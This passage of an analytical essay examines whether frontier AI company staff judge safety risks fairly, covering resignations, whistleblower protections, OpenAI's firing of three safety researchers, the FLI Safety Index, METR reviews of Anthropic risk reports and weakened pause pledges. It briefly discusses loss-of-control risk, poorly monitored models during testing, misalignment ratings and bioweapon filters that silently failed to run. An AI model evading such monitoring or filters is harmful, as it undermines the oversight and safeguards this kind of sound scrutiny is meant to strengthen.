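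According to Vendrov, the constraint also has a loophole, because Anthropic only has to look no worse than Sam Altman. If OpenAI becomes more reckless, Anthropic can become somewhat more reckless too and still be the better of the two. A company's standards could plausibly fall this way without anyone deciding to lower them. The comparison would also give staff the same interest in OpenAI's faults that Zarkesh noticed in himself.

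Much of the essay is interpretation, as Vendrov acknowledges. He says, for example, that he likes to imagine the founders were in a tent at a desert festival when they decided to start Anthropic. His first-hand evidence is limited to his own state of mind and a few facts, such as the policy team's aim of becoming the US government's most trusted adviser. That evidence also dates from when Anthropic was a small fraction of its present size.

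### Google DeepMind, xAI and other departures

Other people have left for reasons mostly unrelated to pace. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 after the company signed a deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner had spent months urging stronger limits and thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. His complaint is about what customers may do with AI. He could hold it and still think Google should build the technology as fast as possible, so it would be a mistake to count him among people who want to slow down.

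Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In his farewell letter, he warned of several simultaneous crises, including AI, and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people at the company to let their values govern their actions. That is closer to Coxon's concern, although Sharma gave few details.

xAI's leavers have said less about safety in their own names. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, went on good terms in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research among other things. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety work at the company was effectively dead. This is a harsher charge than Coxon or Robinson makes, but the speaker was anonymous, so outsiders cannot check that person's job or reasons for leaving.

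OpenAI has lost whole teams as well as individuals. The Next Web lists the group that worked on controlling superintelligence, which the company dissolved in May 2024; the AGI Readiness team, which followed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left during a reorganisation later in 2026. Not all of these changes clearly reflect badly on the company. Brundage left with little bitterness, saying that he expected to have more impact and more freedom to publish outside OpenAI, and the leader of the Mission Alignment team stayed on with the new title of chief futurist.

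### Do they blame money, loyalty or the race?

Hardly any of these people say that money distorted their colleagues' judgment. Coxon mentioned his equity only to show that he had no reason to flatter Anthropic, and Vendrov's mention of "greed" comes closest to a direct accusation. Given the bias blind spot, the lack of accusations is weak evidence that money had no effect. Those who have kept their shares also have a reason to say little about it.

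Loyalty comes up more often, but only among people who left Anthropic. Zarkesh, Vendrov and Coxon each describe a belief that the company must win because others cannot be trusted. Leike and Robinson, who left OpenAI, describe a company in a hurry to ship products. If the difference is real, the own-company exception may be more of an Anthropic belief than an industry-wide one, and commercial pressure may matter more at OpenAI. Three people are weak evidence for that conclusion, and they may have influenced one another. But it would fit with the fact that Anthropic was founded on distrust of OpenAI's leaders and still recruits on its reputation for care.

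People who resigned complain most often about the race. Leike, Coxon and Robinson all say in some form that their employer could not be careful enough at the speed it had chosen. Their claim is about the situation more than anyone's psychology, and it would be true even if every employee judged the danger perfectly. It is also consistent with what the chief executives say about themselves.

Finally, some of it is disagreement about the risk or how to respond to it. Kokotajlo thought that AGI was near and that OpenAI was unprepared. Hubinger and Coxon have both worked at the same company and seem to hold similar views of the danger, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to work there, which doesn't require either of them to be biased.

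### Did they change their minds before or after leaving?

If pay and loyalty keep people from seeing a danger, some of them should see it only after the pay and loyalty are gone. Zarkesh reports that this happened to him, but almost no one else does. By the time he wrote, he had also gained new evidence from conversations with outsiders, so his incentives were not the only thing that had changed.

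The others mostly left because of views they already held. Coxon reached his conclusion two months before a share grant, and Turner argued his case inside Google for months. Self-interest did not stop them from reaching these views, but it may have stopped some colleagues, who therefore never resigned or wrote anything. Vendrov falls somewhere in between, because he felt at the time that something was wrong but only worked out an explanation later.

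Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who helped pioneer the deep learning methods behind today's models, gives a similar account. In an open letter (*Bengio*, 2026), he says that he minimised colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come. He held no shares in a frontier company, so pride in his work was apparently enough to bias his judgement. Zarkesh also describes pride having this effect.

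### A few critics among thousands

Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what she says, but she can still be wrong. It also doesn't show how many of her colleagues agree with her, because people who think their company is reckless are much more likely than others to resign and say so.

Suppose that 10% of a company's staff think it is reckless, and that they are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to resign publicly. There will then be 20 critics for every 9 defenders among the people who resign publicly, so 69% of them will call the company reckless, although 90% of employees disagree. If half the staff thought it was reckless, the figure would be 95%. A handful of public resignations would not be enough to tell these two companies apart.

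Very few employees leave. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh are three people from Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300, or about one in 1,800. For each of them, nearly 180 Anthropic employees signed the July letter while still working there. About 600 Google staff had reportedly opposed the Pentagon deal that Turner resigned over, and most of them presumably kept their jobs. If Anthropic's voluntary departure rate is 1%, about 50 people leave each year, almost all of them quietly.

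However, staying at a company is a poor measure of confidence in it. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a mood close to fatalism, in which "people have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Any comparison of people who left with people who stayed would count such employees as satisfied, though they may think the company is reckless and still prefer to be inside it.

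Where people go next also matters, because a researcher who criticises one company and joins another has a new employer that benefits from the criticism. Leike's later opinions of OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same caution as those of anyone else at Anthropic, though his move there does not show that he was wrong about OpenAI. Coxon, by contrast, left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein model AlphaFold, left in the same week of June, one for each of the two rivals. It would be rash to treat these moves as evidence of which company is safest.

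People who resign can acquire other interests, such as an audience, a book or a job at a group that campaigns against their old employer. Some of Coxon's critics alleged links to fellowships funded by safety advocates, though paddo judges the allegation thin while noting that nobody has answered it. It makes sense to separate what people saw at a company from what they concluded. Robinson describes how OpenAI prepares its launches, and former colleagues could contradict that description in detail. But his judgment that the company takes too little care depends on how dangerous he thinks the models are, and he has no more authority on that question than the people who stayed.

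### Should people who care about safety leave?

Bengio published his letter on 8 October 2026 and addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asks those who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects the own-company exception, without using that term. He writes that each American company claims that it alone would deploy the technology morally, but that none of them is prepared to build it safely.

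He has an interest in the answer. His nonprofit, LawZero, wants to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it lacks time and "people like you". The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to it. But he discloses all this in the letter and concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that employees have and the public doesn't.

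Coxon's resignation shows how useful employees who stay can be. He made an alarming claim about what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton could confirm it because they had stayed. Without them, the claim would have rested on the word of one former employee.

Resignations also change the mix of views inside a company. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, 40 of whom doubt the company's plans. If 30 of the doubters leave and the company replaces them with 30 recruits, six of whom share those doubts, the team has 16 doubters instead of 40. Carlsmith's reason for joining Anthropic, that the industry would be worse without people trying to do careful work in it, therefore also gives doubters some reason to stay.

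It applies less well to people like Coxon. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company slows down a little, but losing a safety researcher mostly makes it less cautious. Bengio is appealing to people who prioritise safety, so if he persuaded them one at a time, he might weaken the companies' safety work more than he slowed them down.

Resignations could put more pressure on a company if enough safety staff left together. Companies need these staff to test their models, reassure regulators and attract recruits, and could not easily replace a whole team. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit together, but no safety team has tried this over the pace of AI.

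## What keeps doubtful employees from speaking?

People who resign in public are usually more critical of their company than the colleagues they leave behind. Public statements by the staff who stay probably make employees seem more trusting than they are. An employee who doubts her company may lose her job or influence, or be sued, if she says so, while one who trusts it can speak with little risk.

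Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees are confident in its safety and 400 are doubtful. If 5% of the confident employees say so publicly but only 1% of the doubtful ones do, outsiders will hear from 30 confident people and 4 doubtful ones. About 88% of the people who speak will be confident, compared with 60% of the staff, even if they are all sincere.

### Secrets and accuracy

Every frontier AI company makes its staff promise to keep secrets, often for good reasons. Leaked training methods could help a careless rival, and discussing a security hole before someone has fixed it can be dangerous. But the best evidence for a doubt, such as a failed test or an ignored warning, is usually secret too. An employee may be free to say that she is worried but not why, which makes her easy to dismiss.

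Even employees who want to speak publicly can find it tiring. *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests that an outside observer posted in about 2024, suggested that the company encourage staff to discuss their views publicly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he already felt welcome to do so, but that being accurate without revealing anything confidential took far more effort than people might think. Each claim needs a public source, and so does any jargon that might reveal something confidential. He routinely shows his comments to several colleagues before posting them, and often rewrites them. He called public writing "absolutely exhausting", partly because a loud minority of readers is so hostile, and guessed that most of his colleagues do little of it.

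Adam Scholl, one of the critics in that discussion, thought the task was stressful mainly because Anthropic's plan made so little sense. That may be part of the reason, but even a good plan would be hard to defend without mentioning anything learned at work. A third reader had often heard that Anthropic's decisions would look better to anyone who knew what happened behind the scenes, so secrecy can hide good news as well as bad. It probably still favours the company, because managers can release a flattering fact whenever they like, and an employee who shows her drafts to colleagues will find it easier to post a defence of her employer than an attack.

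Clear rules make it easier for employees to speak. Hatfield-Dodds runs introductory safety courses at Anthropic that separate public from confidential material, so staff know what they can discuss with friends and family.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism even when the facts are already public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one that lasted for life and barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which for some was most of what they owned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its tender offers, so even people who kept their equity might have had no way to sell it.

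Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms also bound the company.

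A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. It also made their silence misleading. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed how rarely former OpenAI employees criticised the company could easily have concluded that they were content.

Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

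### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

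The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted a culture in which staff could criticise companies publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies have some reason to resist this, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. But without such a rule, a company that ignores an internal report could also stop anyone outside from hearing about it.

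The signers thought existing law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report crimes, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). For example, American law lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but this is little help if she thinks her company is taking a terrible but legal risk.

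Some OpenAI employees went to the authorities anyway. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission by July 2024. Five senators also wrote to Altman after employees warned that the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. In another letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first and changed its account only after a former employee reported the test.

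### Three dismissals in 2026

Current employees can also judge the risk of speaking by what happens to their colleagues. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

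OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

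Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. It also mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Any company would tighten its security after that, and it might be unable to describe what had leaked without revealing more.

The three deny leaking anything, and each reports a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was for the way he had communicated with METR, and he says that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to his inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and told him within minutes when she clicked on a sensitive message by accident. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI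 systems' reasoning readable, and he believed senior leaders supported this work. He says OpenAI told him that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", a remark quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three consider these reasons pretexts. There isn't enough public evidence to show who is right. The three separate reasons could be excuses or parts of the pattern that OpenAI says it found. People often use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the messages that vanished might have settled the question.

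Koch and the other two writers accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks before the dismissals became public. But a company can sincerely want to give evaluators access and also to control what individual employees tell them. The accusation is strongest in Korbak's case, if he shared only what his job required.

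In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire them. If their colleagues knew which rule the three had broken, they could obey it and keep talking to METR. Since they don't know, their safest choice is to avoid outside groups altogether. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such groups, which would help whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

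They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company), including METR.

A similar dispute arose after OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said he was fired because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's claim that such discussions were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. An employee who remembers both cases might reasonably avoid talking to outside researchers, even though four disputed dismissals in more than two years are not many for a company of OpenAI's size.

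### Losing influence

Most employees who voice a doubt will not lose their jobs. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager might stop inviting an employee to meetings, or give computing power to someone else's project. The employee could seldom prove that this was punishment, and might not be sure herself.

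Such losses matter most to people who joined a company to make it safer. A safety researcher needs product teams to answer her questions and executives to take her warnings seriously. If she criticises them publicly over a small matter, they may not listen when something worse happens. She therefore has a good reason to save her credibility for a more important argument, but she can give herself that same reason every time.

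The own-company exception gives employees another, unselfish reason to stay silent. Someone who wants AI to go well and believes her company is the most careful in the race may keep quiet about its real faults, because she worries that public criticism will drive away customers or recruits and help a more reckless rival. If many of her colleagues do the same, outsiders and new employees who are deciding whether to trust the company will hear less of the evidence against it.

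Employees may also think speaking would achieve nothing. In a letter that Constantin describes, twenty House Democrats told Altman that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that new models were poorly monitored during testing. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that the executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August.

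This case also shows why public silence is a poor guide to what people say at work. The two employees raised the problem with the people who could have acted on it, but before the attack, an outsider could not have known that anyone at OpenAI had done so.

### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, fills part of the gap in protection that the "Right to Warn" signers described. It protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

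But the new protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. The three people OpenAI fired probably had qualifying jobs, but SB 53 might not cover what they told METR or Redwood Research, even if their account is accurate.

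The European Union's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law would probably not help her much if her American employer found out and fired her. Google DeepMind's headquarters, in London, are also outside the EU.

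A federal law could cover the whole American industry. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. It would not protect leaks to the press. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026 asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, which suggests they did not think federal law already prevented such firings.

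Companies' own policies are also hard to assess. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has been pressing the others to publish theirs, but cautions that a published policy may not work. *Call on AI Companies* alleges that several companies' internal policies break the EU directive, but does not name the companies.

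### Do shares keep people quiet?

The best evidence on equity and whistleblowing comes from accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines firms that had misstated their accounts. Fortune (2017) puts the sample at 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. While misreporting, these firms granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at similar firms that were not misreporting.

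The misreporting firms that avoided a whistleblower had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those that had one. The first figure is 78% higher, but this does not mean that options made whistleblowing 78% less likely.

Call and colleagues think managers used options to discourage employees from reporting them. The firms granted 32% fewer options once the misreporting stopped, which fits that explanation. But a firm whose shares are rising on false profits may grant more options simply because it is hiring quickly and employees want them, and fewer after the scandal because employees no longer do. Firms that grant fewer options may also differ in other ways that make people more likely to report them. In a published response, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

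Economic theory is unclear on whether shares keep people quiet. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that long-term shareholders should want someone to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. It also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely. Someone who can sell soon has a reason to keep quiet until she has sold. This complicates any test based on the end of Anthropic's lock-up, which might otherwise show whether shares keep employees quiet, because some may stay silent in the weeks before they can sell and speak only afterwards.

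The effect could be larger at AI companies than at these firms because employees may hold more equity. When Anthropic listed, its employees held options and other awards equal to more than a fifth of its outstanding shares, although these had built up over several years. But the effect could also be smaller, because exposing an accounting fraud almost always lowers the share price that the fraud had raised, whereas a warning about AI safety may do little to the price. Some investors might even take the warning as a sign that the company's models are powerful.

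### How much goes unsaid?

A good anonymous survey could show how many employees have doubts that they do not voice. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and what happens to the concerns they do raise. The survey was still collecting answers in June 2026. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the results will not show whether speaking up is easier at one company than at another. Unhappy employees may also be more likely to answer.

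So far there are only scattered cases. AIWI has documented 6 insiders who raised concerns under their own names and 16 who did so anonymously, and finds that anonymous reports have become much more common than public ones. We would expect this if people feared the consequences of speaking. Outsiders also cannot easily check anonymous claims.

Plenty of employees do speak, though, so it would be hard to argue that people at these companies are too frightened to say that AI is dangerous. More than a thousand signed the July letter on pace, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Three Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon's account while they still worked there, and Turner argued against Google's Pentagon deal for months before he resigned. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside the companies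 that employ them.

Signing the July letter took little courage, however, because it criticised no company and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, nearly a quarter of the people on the launch-day list did not give their names. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity or worked at companies that had not endorsed the letter. But if that many people preferred anonymity when asking the government for help, more would presumably want it when accusing their own managers of ignoring a failed test.

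Employees' public statements are a better guide to how dangerous they think AI is than to how well their own company is handling it. Hubinger could put the risk of extinction above 10% without revealing a secret or blaming a colleague. An engineer who said publicly that her company had skipped a safety check would have to do both, and the colleague she blamed might have the power to fire her.

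## Do outside checks bear out the companies' view of themselves?

Employees' public statements are a poor guide to how well their company handles its own risks, but outsiders have started to check. Their findings allow a rough test of the charge that insiders' judgment is biased. If the charge is true, we would expect companies to rate themselves more highly than outside assessors do, to loosen their rules when the rules put them at a disadvantage, and to make mistakes that usually favour them.

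All of this could also happen without bias. Someone under competitive pressure may see a danger clearly and accept it anyway because a rival would accept it. Someone else may change a policy because of new information. Motivated reasoning is the best explanation when people seem to have believed something that their own evidence did not support.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, but they also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded the companies against an absolute standard. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator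 should count. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place and a C in another, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

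By this measure, Anthropic's employees are right if they think their company is the most careful of the five. But its overall lead over OpenAI is only about one step on the scale, and the two have the same grade for existential safety, the category that matters most to the own-company exception. That grade covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that none of the top three companies had an explicit safety strategy, and that these three beat the others only on safety research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

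Two companies with the same D+ could still pose quite different risks, since the experts graded preparations and did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the grades don't support the belief that Anthropic is much safer than OpenAI.

The assessors have leanings of their own. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. It organised a statement to that effect, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Two of the seven experts run campaigning groups. One of the groups is Encode, which also employs Nathan Calvin, who published the list of Anthropic's inconsistencies. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but people can be biased without a financial reason. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet will probably give low marks to any plan for building it.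 That should lower every company's grade, but would not obviously change their ranking.

Openness also raises a company's grades on the index. The institute concedes that it can't easily tell a company with bad practices from one that publishes little. If we leave out "information sharing" and average the other five letter grades, Anthropic gets 2.4, OpenAI about 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.3, so the order stays the same, though secrecy could still lower grades in the other areas. But the institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true, which helps any company that exaggerates. It admits that it may undervalue safety culture, which employees know best and outsiders can hardly see.

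The companies were not asked to grade themselves, so the index tests the first prediction only indirectly. It found that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but did not list Anthropic's, were more reassuring than their companies' conduct justified. Competitive pressure explains this at least as well as motivated reasoning, because a company competing for customers would issue reassuring messages whatever its leaders believed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had publicly conceded that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which is close to what the reviewers found.

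### Anthropic's ratings of its own models

A better test is to compare a company's view of its models with an outsider's view of the same models. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports rating the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe, and the evaluator METR has reviewed parts of these reports.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating its research as "very low". METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The reviewers also thought that Anthropic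 had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Motivated reasoning fits this case well. Anthropic had a welcome answer from a few of its own employees and seems to have accepted it without asking for much more evidence. But METR was criticising the argument, which could be weak even if the conclusion was right. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so outside review seems to have corrected whatever bias there was.

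By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's reviewers broadly agreed with the new rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Mowshowitz's summary is that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low. The change in rating probably reflects new information, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have left the rating alone.

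In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. This does not look like motivated reasoning, because apparently nobody had decided that the filters were unnecessary. But mistakes of this kind can last longer than others, because customers complain within hours if a filter wrongly blocks them, while nobody complains about a missing filter. A company that fixes problems as it hears about them will therefore be left with more mistakes that make its products easier to use than mistakes that make them safer, even if its staff have no bias.

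### Promises to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, with an exception for extreme emergencies. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the new position as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

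Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI can now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it might pause development if a model reached a dangerous threshold before the protections were ready, but the reviewers judged that later versions had effectively cancelled this. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk, and one reviewer found that it had since backed away from that promise too. The institute's reviewers thought all the developers now believed they need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't.

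Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic made the change because it needed the flexibility, and the policy itself warns that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. Version 3.0 also distinguishes absolute risk, the danger that a company's models pose, from marginal risk, the danger they add given that everyone else's models already exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, jokes that low marginal risk amounts to "you should see the other guy".

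Considering marginal risk makes sense for some dangers. If a rival already sells a model that will explain how to make a weapon, a second one gives an attacker little extra help. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. That company's marginal risk is about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as its absolute risk of 5%, even though the other four continue.

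All three explanations fit the weakened promises. If motivated reasoning was at work, people would tend to find good arguments against a rule at about the time it began to bind, and by early 2026 the models were getting close to the capabilities the rules were written for. Competitive pressure had also grown, and several companies referred to their competitors in the new rules. In 2023 the companies could still reasonably hope that rivals would copy a promise to pause or that governments would make it compulsory, but they had since learned that this was less likely. If each explanation made the change 80 or 90 per cent likely, the change should barely affect anyone's view of which is true.

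The new information alone does not seem sufficient, though. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause alone has little purpose unless it holds when competitors refuse to pause. The company made the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, and withdrew it once it did. People usually behave this way under competitive pressure, and they can do so without deceiving themselves.

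In return, version 3.0 introduced the regular risk reports and an aim to seek outside reviews of them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic used them to reveal alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He still expects companies to change a threshold once one of their models crosses it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated research and biological weapons, although an update can make a rule stricter or looser.

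### How fast was Anthropic's research going?

One of those thresholds soon became relevant. Cotra (2026) describes its July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

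In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

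An estimate of 1.97 is very weak evidence that the true figure is below two. If the estimate's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" would still be far too confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

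This is the clearest case of an error in a company's own favour, and motivated reasoning does not explain it particularly well. People who had fooled themselves would have been just as confident in private, but the private version contained doubts that were missing from the public one. It looks more like the company chose the most comfortable of several defensible sentences.

It is also unclear whether the error helped Anthropic. The lower figure kept the company under its safety threshold, but Anthropic was a few months away from selling shares, and investors might have preferred to hear that its research was going twice as fast. Almost any mistake about AI's speed can look self-serving afterwards, because each answer would please one of a company's audiences. To test the charge fairly, a critic would have to decide in advance which error would count as self-serving.

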